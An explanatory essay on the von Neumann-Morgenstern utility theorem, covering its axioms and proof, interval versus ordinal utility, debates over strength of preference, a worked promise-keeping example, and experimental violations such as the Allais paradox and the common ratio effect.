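# What von Neumann-Morgenstern utility says about preferences over actions

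## The theorem, its terms and a worked example

The von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices ought to fit with what it believes and wants. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set it out in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). According to the theorem, if an agent's ranking of risky prospects meets certain conditions, each possible outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that the agent ranks one prospect above another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. A prospect's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

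The theorem is about preferences over risky prospects, but people often apply it to actions and say that an agent "has a utility function" over what it does. How strong this claim is depends on how we define "outcome" and "action".

### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An outcome is whatever the utility function assigns a number to, such as a sum of money, a holiday or a whole life story. The modeler chooses how finely to describe outcomes and has to state that choice, because preferences that violate the axioms under a coarse description may satisfy them under a finer one.

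A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), which formalises the theorem in the proof-checking program Lean 4, defines a lottery as a function that gives each outcome in a finite set a probability of zero or more, with the probabilities summing to one. With three outcomes, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) is a lottery, and so is (1, 0, 0), which yields the first outcome for certain. Ordinary risky choices can also involve lotteries. In Thoma's *Decision Theory*, someone considering a year living on a boat that has an even chance of being seaworthy faces a 50/50 lottery between a year without storm damage and a year with it. The theorem takes the probabilities as given, and Thoma notes that they may be objective chances or the agent's own degrees of belief.

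A mixture is the lottery that results from facing one lottery with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. Li mixes (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with weights 0.6 and 0.4. The first outcome has probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the mixture is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). A mixture can be pictured as two draws, one to pick the lottery and one to play it, but the theory uses only the final probabilities. If an agent cares about the drawing itself, for example because they enjoy suspense, the theorem applies only if the outcomes include that suspense.

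An agent compares lotteries using the relation "at least as good as". It strictly prefers p to q if p is at least as good as q and q is not at least as good as p, and is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. The theory doesn't restrict which outcomes an agent prefers. Bonanno's (2015) game theory textbook gives the example of a British game show in which two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly choose to split or steal a prize of $100,000. A greedy Sarah ranks taking everything first, while a fair-minded Sarah may rank the equal split first, and a utility function can represent either ranking.

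### The four axioms

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. How demanding this is depends on what a preference is. If a preference is what the agent would choose, almost any agent satisfies completeness, since an agent who must choose will choose something. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers treat preference as a judgement that explains choice. Completeness is then more demanding, because people plainly have no judgement about some pairs of options. Thoma's example is a lifelong resident of Germany who has never asked herself whether she would rather live in Nebraska or Wyoming.

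Transitivity requires that if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r. The usual defence is the money pump argument. If someone who holds A is willing to trade it for B, then trade B for C, and then pay a small sum to trade C for A, she will end up with A again but less money.

The continuity axiom requires that if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it. This rules out an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. Many people feel that death is such an outcome when the gain is ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. A common equivalent version requires that, for any three lotteries in strict order, some mixture of the best and worst is better than the middle one and another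 is worse. The order must be strict because if the middle lottery could tie with the best, as Li's wording allows, some mixture of the best with something worse would have to be better than the best, which independence forbids.

Independence is the condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. If p is better than q, then a 30% chance of p with a 70% chance of r is better than a 30% chance of q with a 70% chance of r. The rationale is that only one part of each mixture will happen, so the shared part should not affect how p compares with q.

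This is the axiom that people most famously violate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of a paradox devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain sum. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people choose the chance of $2,500. No utilities fit both answers. After subtracting the 66% chance of $2,400 common to both options, the first answer implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) exceeds 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0). The second implies the reverse. It is still disputed whether this shows a fault in people's choices or in the axiom.

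### The theorem and why it holds

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and the agent has preferences over all the lotteries on them. The preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that p is at least as good as q exactly when EU(p) ≥ EU(q), where

EU(p) = Σ p(x) · u(x),

the sum running over all outcomes x.

The proof constructs the utility function. Fishburn's *Expected utility* summarises a version that also covers sets with no best or worst member. With finitely many outcomes, the proof is simpler. It starts with the best and worst outcomes and assumes the agent is not indifferent between them. If she is, the case is trivial because every outcome gets the same number.

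Among gambles that can yield only the best or the worst outcome, independence implies that a higher chance of the best is always better. For example, a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the best outcome and one with a 0.5 chance agree on nine tenths of their probability. In the remaining tenth, the first gives the best outcome and the second gives the worst. Under independence, the preference between the gambles depends only on that tenth, so the first is better.

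For any outcome x, continuity implies that some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as x. There is only one such gamble, because a higher chance of the best outcome is always better. We define u(x) as the chance of the best outcome in that gamble, so the best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

Finally, take any lottery p and replace each outcome in it with its matching gamble. By independence, no replacement changes how good the lottery is. After all the replacements, the lottery can end only in the best outcome or the worst, and the probability of the best is Σ p(x) · u(x), the expected utility of p. So p is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. Such gambles rank by their probability of the best outcome, so by transitivity lotteries rank by their expected utility.

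On this construction, the utility of x is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between x and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4.

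### What is fixed and what is free

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has to be 4, three quarters of the way up, and the new numbers equal four times the old ones plus one. Any two functions whose expected values represent the same preferences are related by u′ = a·u + b, with a positive. This kind of utility is therefore measured on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and is fixed once a zero and a unit are chosen.

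Ordinal utility is much less constrained, because it represents only the order of the options. Squaring the holiday utilities gives 0, 9/16 and 1, which are still valid ordinal utilities because they keep the three cities in the right order. But they don't work as utilities for lotteries, because the lottery that matches Bangkok now averages 3/4 and Bangkok has only 9/16, although the traveller is indifferent between them.

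Changing the zero and unit of a utility scale doesn't change the ratio of two utility differences. The step from Bangkok up to Cardiff is a third as large as the step from Amsterdam up to Bangkok on both the 0-to-1 scale and the 1-to-5 scale. This ratio has a meaning in terms of gambles, because the traveller will give up a certain trip to Bangkok for a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam only if the chance of Cardiff is more than three times the chance of Amsterdam. In general, an agent is indifferent to a risk when the odds of winning equal the ratio of the utility she could lose to the utility she could gain. The claim that Cardiff is twice as good as Bangkok has no such meaning, because its truth depends on the choice of zero. The numbers also can't be used to compare people. Two travellers with identical preferences get identical utilities even if one hates Amsterdam and the other finds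 it a little dull.

### Do differences measure strength of preference?

There is a dispute, nearly as old as the theorem, over whether the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam three times as strongly as Cardiff to Bangkok. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry refers to strength of preference here, but others think this reading is a mistake.

By the 1930s many economists had stopped treating satisfaction as measurable and worked with preference orderings alone. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book then brought back numerical utilities. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *What's in a name*, Paul Samuelson and William Baumol took the book to claim that the utility of older economics was measurable after all, and Morgenstern himself saw that the word "utility" was unfortunate. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, adds that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the numerical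 character of their function had any normative significance. *Measuring utility* (2019) dates the resulting debate from 1945 to 1955. In a 1954 article on classic and current notions of "measurable utility", Daniel Ellsberg argued that the old and new numbers come from different operations and need not agree. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in *Games and Decisions* (1957), listed as a fallacy the inference that one change is preferred more strongly than another because its utility difference is larger. HET Website's *The Early Debates*, a later survey, likewise calls it misleading to treat the function as a measure of preferences.

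Suppose two travellers are both indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. One likes Bangkok about three quarters of the way between the other two cities and is neutral about risk. The other places Bangkok only halfway, but hates to gamble with a decent holiday and so demands better odds. The theorem assigns Bangkok the same utility for both. That utility reflects both how much an agent likes an outcome and how she feels about risk, and her preferences between lotteries do not separate the two.

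John Harsanyi disagreed, arguing in *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking* (1953) that numerical utility in both fields rests on the same principle. He attributed the apparent differences to factors such as the irrationality of gamblers. Two years later he proved that if each member of a society and an impartial observer all satisfy the axioms, and the observer is indifferent whenever every member is, then the observer's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. He saw this as support for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best arrangement is the one with the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen objected that the utilities being added represent preferences, and that the axioms don't make them proportional to well-being. If well-being were the square of utility, for example, the observer's ranking would stay the same but would no longer follow total well-being.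 John Weymark reviewed the exchange in 1991 and largely agreed with Sen.

Sen's point seems right as far as the mathematics goes. The function u is unique among functions whose expectation reproduces the ranking, and the theorem by itself establishes only the statement about odds. Treating u as a measure of strength of preference requires the further premise that a rational agent averages strengths of preference. Thoma reports one argument for this premise, from Richard Pettigrew: if utility is a real quantity that captures everything an agent cares about, she should follow her best estimate of it, and the best estimate of a quantity is its expectation. The traveller who hates risk could answer that she does not want to be guided by a best estimate alone.

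A related dispute is whether an option's higher utility can explain why an agent should prefer it. Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, asked what "utility" could mean if decision theory is to be a theory of practical rationality. Thoma places him among the constructivists, for whom utility is only a convenient way to represent preferences. On that view, Cardiff has the higher utility because the traveller prefers it, and a number that theorists build from her preferences cannot justify them. Thoma explains that the instruction to maximise expected utility then adds nothing. An agent who satisfies the axioms follows it by acting on the preferences she already has, and an agent who violates them has no utility function to maximise. Constructivists therefore read the instruction as a demand for coherent preferences.

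Realists take utility to be an actual strength of desire, which can be a reason for a choice. Richard Jeffrey, who developed a rival to the standard theory, spoke of degrees of desire. But a realist needs some way to find out those degrees without the theorem. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* describes the standard theory as starting from rational preference and constructing utility from it, and anyone who starts there has to accept the constructivist's point. If an agent ranks keeping a promise above breaking it, a higher utility for keeping it records that ranking and is not an argument for it.

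### A promise, and three meanings of "action"

Someone has promised to help a friend and now finds the promise inconvenient. She can keep it (K), cancel honestly (C) or cancel with a lie (L). Afterwards the friendship thrives, is strained or ends. Grudging help may strain the friendship but will not end it, and a lie harms it only if the friend finds out.

| Action | Thrives | Strained | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
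| K: keep the promise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C: cancel honestly | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| L: cancel with a lie | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

The outcomes are the three conditions of the friendship and nothing else. Whether the agent lied is no part of them.

"Action" can mean a bare label, in which case K, C and L are just three names, and ranking them gives an order with no probabilities attached. It can also mean the lottery that the action produces, so that L is (0.7, 0, 0.3). The theorem applies directly to this second meaning. Any other action with the same row in the table would then be the same object as L, and the agent could have no preference between them, even if the other action involved no lie, because the row for L does not record the lie.

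The remaining meaning comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory derives the probabilities from preferences as well. For Savage, an act is a function from states of the world to outcomes. On this reading, L assigns "thrives" to the states in which the friend never learns of the lie and "ends" to the states in which she does. A function holds more information than a lottery. For example, a bet that wins on heads and a bet that wins on tails are different functions, though with a fair coin they give the same lottery. Savage's acts also include ones that nobody could perform, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of an act that yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

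Let a thriving friendship have utility 1, an ended one 0, and a strained one s. The agent's ranking of the outcomes puts s between 0 and 1 but doesn't determine its value. To find s, the agent compares a friendship that is certain to be strained with a gamble in which chance alone decides whether the friendship thrives or ends. For example, the friendship might end if the friend's employer posts her abroad for good and thrive otherwise, with the agent having no say in the posting. Suppose the agent is indifferent when the chance of thriving is 0.7. Then s = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

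The gamble has to be one that the agent does not bring about. L has the same probabilities, but if she compared a strained friendship with L itself, any dislike of lying could affect her answer, and s would no longer measure only what a strained friendship is worth to her.

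## How utilities of outcomes give utilities of actions

Once the outcomes have utilities, an action's utility is the expected utility of the lottery that it produces. If P(o|a) is the probability of outcome o when the agent performs action a, then

U(a) = Σ P(o|a) · u(o).

With a thriving friendship at 1, a strained one at 0.7 and an ended one at 0, the three actions get these utilities:

- Keeping the promise: U(K) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85
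- Cancelling with a lie: U(L) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70
- Cancelling honestly: U(C) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.69

The agent ranks keeping the promise first and narrowly prefers lying to being honest. Promising and lying enter the calculation only through their effects on the friendship.

### What the formula commits the agent to

The formula fits only an agent with outcome-only preferences, who is indifferent between any two actions that produce the same lottery over outcomes. Such an agent need not be selfish, since the outcomes can include what happens to anybody. But here the outcomes are three conditions of a friendship, and someone who thinks the lie is worse than an honest action that gives those conditions the same probabilities does not have outcome-only preferences.

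An agent who follows the formula also respects stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least that good, and for some outcome a higher chance. K dominates C because it has a higher chance of a thriving friendship (0.5 against 0.2) and no chance of ending the friendship, while C has a 0.1 chance of ending it. The difference in utility is U(K) − U(C) = 0.3 − 0.2s, where s is the utility of a strained friendship, and this is positive for any s between 0 and 1. So an agent who prefers a healthier friendship but ranks C above K can't be following the formula. L doesn't dominate K or C, and neither of them dominates L, because L has the highest chance of a thriving friendship and also the highest chance of an ended one.

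When one action dominates, the agent can choose it from the ranking of outcomes alone, without numerical utilities. This is true of both versions of Sarah in Bonanno's game show example. If Steven splits, the greedy Sarah gets $100,000 by stealing and $50,000 by splitting, and if he steals she gets nothing either way, so she steals. The fair-minded Sarah likes the equal split best and would rather Steven had the money than nobody did, so splitting is better for her whatever Steven does. Sarah would need numerical utilities if she most wanted to take everything but still preferred Steven winning to nobody winning. If Steven splits with probability q, she should steal only if q times the utility she gains by stealing when he splits exceeds (1 − q) times the utility she loses by stealing when he steals, which leaves them both with nothing.

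The theory also implies that moving a tenth of the probability from "ends" to "thrives" adds 0.1 to an action's utility, whatever the starting probabilities. Raising the chance of a thriving friendship from 0 to 0.1 therefore adds as much utility as raising it from 0.9 to 1. Of the theory's commitments, this is the one that experiments have most called into question.

### Working back from a ranking of actions

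Often we know how an agent ranks her actions and want to infer how she values the outcomes. Suppose we know that she prefers a thriving friendship to a strained one, and a strained friendship to one that ends, but we don't know s, the utility she assigns to the strained friendship. Each comparison she makes between actions then puts a bound on s.

K is better than L if 0.5 + 0.5s exceeds 0.7, which means s is above 0.4. L is better than C if 0.7 exceeds 0.2 + 0.7s, which means s is below 5/7, or about 0.714. Of the six strict rankings, three put C above K, and no value of s produces them. Each of the other three holds only for s in a certain interval.

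| Ranking, best first | Values of s that fit |
|---|---|
| L, K, C | below 0.4 |
| K, L, C | between 0.4 and 5/7 |
| K, C, L | above 5/7 |

The agent's own value of 0.7 lies in the middle interval, but so does 0.5. More actions would narrow the range. If she could also choose between an action certain to strain the friendship and various gambles on whether it thrived or ended, each comparison would place s above or below another number. The theorem gives an exact value for s only because it assumes that she has ranked every such gamble.

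The same method works with more outcomes, but the utilities that fit form a region instead of an interval. *Random Rank-Dependent Expected Utility* (2021) points out that a strict ranking of finitely many lotteries needs only one inequality for each pair of neighbours, because the rest follow. Ten ranked actions therefore give nine inequalities. Each is linear in the utilities, so a standard linear programming routine can quickly check whether any utilities satisfy them all. Such a routine can also find the highest and lowest value each utility could take.

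All of this assumes that the agent has outcome-only preferences. Suppose she ranks K first, then C, then L. She might assign a strained friendship a utility of 0.8, which gives C 0.76 and L 0.70. Or she might assign it 0.7, as before, and rank L last because she dislikes lying. Setting s to 0.8 makes the formula fit her ranking in both cases, so a good fit is no sign that we have understood her preferences.

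The mistake would make us mispredict another of her choices. From her ranking of C above L, we would infer that s is above 5/7. We would then predict that she prefers a friendship that is certain to be strained to the gamble on her friend's posting abroad, when the gamble gives a 0.71 chance of a thriving friendship. In fact she would take the gamble, since she values a strained friendship only as much as a 0.7 chance of a thriving one. Her choice here depends only on how she values the outcomes. To measure how much she dislikes lying, we would need other choices, such as choices between gambles over which action she performs.

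### An exact test for a ranking

Some rankings fit no outcome utilities whatever, and there is an exact test for finding them. Take a finite list of strict preferences: p₁ over q₁, p₂ over q₂, and so on up to pₙ over qₙ. Some utility function fits the whole list if and only if there are no weights w₁, …, wₙ, none negative and adding up to one, for which

Σ wᵢ pᵢ = Σ wᵢ qᵢ.

In words, no mixture of the preferred lotteries may equal the same mixture of the dispreferred ones.

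A ranking that fails this test fits no utilities, because the expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its parts. If each pᵢ has a higher expected utility than its qᵢ, the mixture of the p's has a higher expected utility than the mixture of the q's, so the two can't be the same lottery.

The proof of the other direction is geometric. Each preference gives a list of differences, dᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ, with one entry for each outcome. A utility function fits if, for every i, multiplying each entry of dᵢ by the utility of its outcome and adding up gives a positive total. If the ranking passes the test, no weighted average of the d's is zero, so the average nearest to zero is itself nonzero. Its entries are utilities that fit. If they gave some dᵢ a total of zero or less, a small step from the nearest average towards dᵢ would reach another weighted average even closer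 to zero, which is impossible.

Mathematicians call results of this type separation theorems. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves one that also holds for infinite sets. He uses it to extend expected utility to agents whose indifference is not transitive, a theory he credits largely to Robert Aumann. Such an agent might be indifferent between $35 for certain and an even gamble on $100, and between that gamble and $36, but still prefer $36 to $35. Fishburn shows that, under suitable axioms, there is a utility function that gives lottery A a higher expected utility than lottery B whenever the agent strictly prefers A to B. Several quite different functions may meet this condition, just as many values of s fit the ranking K, L, C.

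In the promise example, suppose an agent prefers a thriving friendship to a strained one, a strained one to an ended one, and C to K. If these preferences get weights of 3/14, 1/14 and 10/14, the mixture of the preferred lotteries and the mixture of the dispreferred lotteries both give a 5/14 chance of a thriving friendship, an 8/14 chance of a strained one and a 1/14 chance of an ended one. The list therefore fails the test, as it should, because K dominates C. Without the two preferences between outcomes, the preference for C over K passes the test, since someone who wanted the friendship to end might well choose C.

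The exact test can also reject rankings that look consistent with independence. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) gives an example with five lotteries over numbers of tokens. Lottery 1 is an even chance of 50 or nothing, and lottery 2 is an even chance of 30 or 10. Lottery 3 is an equal mixture of lotteries 1 and 2. Lottery 4 is an equal mixture of lottery 1 and another lottery, and lottery 5 is an equal mixture of lottery 2 and that same other lottery. If someone prefers 1 to 2, independence requires her to rank 3 between them and 4 above 5. If she prefers 2 to 1, she must still rank 3 between them, but 5 above 4. Of the 120 possible rankings of the five lotteries, 20 meet these conditions, but only 10 fit any assignment of utilities to the prizes.

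One of the rankings that fail is 4, 1, 3, 2, 5. It has 3 between 1 and 2, and 4 above 5. But the expected utilities of 4 and 5 differ by only half as much as those of 1 and 2, so 1 and 2 can't both lie between 4 and 5. This can be shown with weights of 2/5 on the preference for 4 over 1, 2/5 on the preference for 2 over 5, and 1/5 on the preference for 1 over 2.

*From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) uses the same method to look for new violations of expected utility. It uses algorithms to generate pairs of lottery choices that might violate the theory, then checks whether the inequalities for each pair have a solution in which more money always has more utility.

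### The Allais choices

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a simpler version of Allais's problem than the one with $2,400. They asked 95 people to make two hypothetical choices, with amounts in Israeli pounds.

| Choice | Option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 for certain | 80% |
| First | 4,000 with probability 0.8 | 20% |
| Second | 3,000 with probability 0.25 | 35% |
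| Second | 4,000 with probability 0.2 | 65% |

Dividing both chances of winning in the first pair by four gives the second pair. Economists call the change in people's answers the common ratio effect.

Someone who gives the majority answer both times prefers 3,000 for certain to a 0.8 chance of 4,000, and a 0.2 chance of 4,000 to a 0.25 chance of 3,000. Suppose we weight the first preference by 1/5 and the second by 4/5.

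| Mixture | 4,000 | 3,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she prefers | 4/5 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 1/5 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.64 |
| What she rejects | 1/5 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 4/5 × 0.25 = 0.20 | 0.64 |

The mixtures are identical, so no utility function for money fits her choices, whatever her attitude to risk. If the utility of nothing is zero, her first choice requires the utility of 3,000 to be more than four fifths of the utility of 4,000, and her second requires it to be less. A utility function could fit her choices only if the outcomes were described more finely, for example by treating getting nothing after turning down a certain 3,000 as worse than getting nothing otherwise.

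The weights can also be read as the chances of facing each decision. Suppose she will face the first choice with probability 1/5 and the second with probability 4/5, and plans to give the majority answer in each. The opposite plan would give her the same chances of each prize. Yet she strictly prefers her own answer in both decisions, so she should be willing to pay a small fee each time to keep it. She would then be paying for a lottery that she could have had for free. *Revealed preference, stochastic dominance, and the expected utility hypothesis* (Border, 1992) proves more generally that a pattern of choices either fits expected utility or is "ex ante dominated for some prior". *Revealed preference and linear utility* (1993) also studies conditions on what an agent chooses, rather than on a ranking she reports.

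A defender of the axioms can use this against the majority answers, but it won't convince everybody. Someone who gives those answers may reply that she never faces a lottery over the two decisions. She may say that she faces one decision or the other, and that when a certain 3,000 is offered, she would like to have it.

### How many people violate the formula?

The shares in the experiment describe a group, so we can't infer from them that any given person violates expected utility. Since 80% and 65% add up to 145%, at least 45% of the subjects must have given both majority answers. Kahneman and Tversky reported that over half violated the theory. But people sometimes choose carelessly, and *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) is about how to test the theory when choices are partly random.

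If people differed only in their utilities and made no errors, the share choosing 3,000 would be the same in both pairs. It fell from 80% to 35%, so differences in utility alone can't explain the choices. The choices are harder to interpret if people make errors. Suppose each person adds a random error to each lottery's expected utility, and the errors are equally large in both pairs. The gap in expected utility between the two options is four times as wide in the first pair as in the second. So someone who prefers 3,000 may choose it nearly always in the first pair but only a little over half the time in the second. Someone who prefers 4,000 chooses 3,000 no more often in the first pair than in the second.

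A group of error-prone expected-utility maximisers can therefore choose 3,000 up to twice as often in the first pair as in the second, which here would be 70%. The actual figure was 80%, but with only 95 subjects a ten-point difference could easily be luck. So the experiment is weaker evidence about individuals than it looks, although it clearly shows the pattern in groups.

The pattern seems robust. According to IPS News' *the science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020), researchers asked more than 4,000 people in 19 countries the 1979 questions, with the amounts adjusted for local incomes, and found the same tendencies on 16 of the 17 questions.

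Quah (2025) reports an experiment that tested all the axioms together, subject by subject, rather than independence alone. For the vast majority of subjects, departures from independence were small relative to departures from ordering (completeness and transitivity), from respect for stochastic dominance, or from both. If this is right, many people whose choices fail the equal-mixtures test either have no consistent ranking for independence to apply to or choose lotteries that are plainly worse than others on offer, rather than having a stable ranking that just violates independence.

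Inattention may also make the formula fail. The five lotteries in *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* come from an online experiment in which 2,135 people had to do easy, moderate or hard sums to work out the prizes. At every level of difficulty, the data rejected the hypothesis that people considered all the options and maximised expected utility, even allowing for different tastes. The data did not reject a model in which people maximised expected utility among only the options they noticed. That model is more flexible, so it fits more easily, but its success means that the formula can fail because people overlook options as well as because of how they value outcomes.

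### Lotteries that no action produces

The theorem assumes that the agent ranks every lottery over the outcomes, though most of these lotteries are not actions available to her. Fishburn gives an example where this matters in practice. The owner of a small construction firm is bidding for a job that will cost him $200,000 to complete. A higher bid means more profit but a lower chance of getting the job. Because work is scarce, he is indifferent between doing the job at a $10,000 loss and not getting it.

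To find the owner's utilities, we ask him about gambles. He is indifferent between a certain profit of $10,000 and an even gamble between losing $10,000 and making $100,000. He is also indifferent between a certain profit of $50,000 and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of making $100,000 and a 0.2 chance of losing $10,000. If we give the loss utility 0 and the $100,000 profit utility 1, then a $10,000 profit has utility 0.5 and a $50,000 profit has utility 0.8. Not getting the job has utility 0, so the utility of a bid is the chance of winning multiplied by the utility of the profit. A bid of $210,000 is better than one of $250,000 if it is more than 1.6 times as likely to win. Fishburn uses the owner's estimates of his chances of winning and finds that the best bid is about $206,000.

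Each bid leads either to one particular profit or to no job, so no bid gives the owner a gamble between losing $10,000 and making $100,000. But we need his answers about such gambles to get the utilities, and we need the utilities to compare the bids. This is one of Fishburn's two reasons for having the axioms cover all lotteries, including those that "may correspond to no actual strategies". The other is mathematical convenience, because the set of all lotteries contains every mixture of its members, and the set of available actions usually doesn't.

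However, the axioms require much more than a ranking of the available actions. None of K, L and C is a mixture of the other two, so independence places no direct constraint on how the agent ranks them. If she ranks K first, then L, then C, her utility s for a strained friendship might be 0.5 or 0.7. These values give the same ranking of the three actions but different complete rankings of lotteries. For example, if the gamble on her friend's posting gives a 0.6 chance of a thriving friendship, she would prefer it to a certain strain with s at 0.5 but not with s at 0.7. If she has never thought about gambles like that, she may have no such preference, and her ranking of the three actions doesn't supply one.

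## Ranking actions when there are no gambles over them

Suppose we ignore the condition of the friendship and treat the actions themselves as the outcomes. The agent then ranks three outcomes: K (keep the promise), C (cancel honestly) and L (cancel with a lie). Suppose also that she has no preferences about mixtures of them, such as letting a coin decide whether she keeps the promise or cancels with a lie.

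Without gambles over actions, only two of the four axioms, completeness and transitivity, still constrain an agent's ranking. Independence is about how she compares mixtures, and here there are none to compare. Continuity requires some mixture of the best and worst of three actions to be exactly as good as the middle one. No such mixture exists here, whatever she prefers, so the axiom can't distinguish one ranking from another and we have to drop it.

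### Every ranking has a utility function

With finitely many actions, these two axioms are enough for numbers to represent the agent's ranking. Each action's number can be the count of actions, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If the agent ranks K first, then C, then L, the numbers are 3, 2 and 1.

This works for any two actions a and b. If a is at least as good as b, by transitivity a is also at least as good as everything that b is at least as good as, so a's number is no lower than b's. If a is strictly better than b, a's count includes a itself and b's doesn't, so a's number is higher.

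Every ranking of n actions, with or without ties, can be represented by a utility function. There are n! strict rankings, which is 6 for three actions and 3,628,800 for ten. Allowing ties raises the number for three actions to 13.

When the utilities of K, C and L depended only on the condition of the friendship, anyone who preferred a healthier friendship couldn't rank C above K, which ruled out three of the six strict rankings. When the actions themselves are the outcomes, all six are possible. So if we know only that an agent has a utility function over these three actions, we can't tell which she will choose.

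### What the numbers mean

The numbers 3, 2 and 1 are only ordinal utilities, so any other three numbers in descending order, such as 100, 2 and 1, represent the ranking K, C, L just as well. Choosing K gives K for certain, so its expected utility is 1 × u(K), which is just u(K). Maximising expected utility here therefore means picking the action at the top of the agent's ranking.

We also can't say how much better one action is than another. If K, C and L have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, the gap between K and C is the same size as the gap between C and L. If the utilities are 100, 2 and 1, the first gap is 98 times as large as the second. Both sets of utilities represent the same preferences, so neither ratio is a fact about the agent. Earlier, with L at 0.70 and C at 0.69, we could say that she narrowly preferred lying to honesty, because those numbers came from her preferences over lotteries.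 If we keep only the order of the three actions, we can't say whether she prefers one narrowly. Economists call utility "cardinal" when the numbers represent more than an order. According to the encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern*, the theorem's utilities are cardinal only because of the probabilities in the lotteries.

The agent may find keeping the promise far better than either alternative, but her ranking of the three actions is not evidence that she does. We would need to know something else, such as how much money she would give up to keep the promise, or how she ranks gambles over which action she performs.

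The economist Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" thought that all utility gives only an order. They held that choices are the only secure evidence about utility, and that choices between options with certain outcomes reveal only an order. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more, and von Neumann later rediscovered the idea. The ordinalists' conclusion still holds for an agent with no preferences about gambles.

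### A world without chance

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, imagines an agent that can perfectly predict a deterministic universe. The agent doesn't need probabilities, so most of the axioms are irrelevant to it. Shah says we learn from the theorem only that the agent's ordering of outcomes is transitive. He was arguing that nobody can show from the theorem alone that AI systems would be dangerous.

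Strictly speaking, completeness remains as well. Shah assumes it when he describes the agent by a procedure that picks one outcome from every pair. His example also depends on the agent's perfect foresight. Even if the laws of physics determine how a coin will land, someone who can't predict the toss still has to weigh the possibilities, and the theorem can use her degrees of belief as probabilities. An agent with perfect foresight could still have preferences about gambles, and the axioms would apply to them, but the agent would never have a chance to act on those preferences.

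Shah suggests thinking of a utility function as a compact description of how an agent chooses. With N outcomes there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so for ten outcomes we would need to record 45 choices. If the choices are transitive, we can instead list the ten outcomes in order of preference. Once we add lotteries, there are infinitely many pairs, too many to list. But if the agent satisfies the axioms, ten numbers still determine every choice (ignoring, as Shah does, that a real number can have infinitely many digits).

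A utility function is a far shorter way to record preferences over lotteries than listing them all, but without lotteries it is no shorter than the ordered list of actions, which already contains all the information. In both cases, the ten numbers can be anything. Shah points out that people often draw stronger conclusions by adding conditions that are not part of the theorem, such as that more money always has more utility.

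### What is still excluded

An agent with cyclic preferences has no utility function. If she prefers K to C, C to L, and L to K, then u(K) would have to be greater than itself. For three actions with a strict preference between each pair, there are eight possible sets of preferences. Six are rankings and two are cycles. For ten actions, there are about 35 trillion possible sets, and only about one in ten million is free of cycles. Someone who picked a preference at random for each pair would almost certainly violate transitivity. But transitivity allows every ranking, so any action can come top.

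An agent whose preferences have gaps has no utility function either. Suppose she has no view about how honest cancellation compares with lying. Any two numbers are either equal or unequal, so a utility function would have to represent her as indifferent or as preferring one of the two. But a gap is not indifference. If she were indifferent, any small improvement to honest cancellation, such as a free coffee, should make her prefer it, whereas if she has no view, the coffee may leave her as undecided as before.

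We can always fill such gaps without contradicting the agent's existing preferences. Dean's lecture slides, *Utility Maximization 2*, use Edward Szpilrajn's theorem that any transitive but incomplete ranking can be extended to a complete one that keeps all its strict preferences. An observer could therefore find numbers that agree with every preference the agent has, but those numbers would also imply preferences that she lacks.

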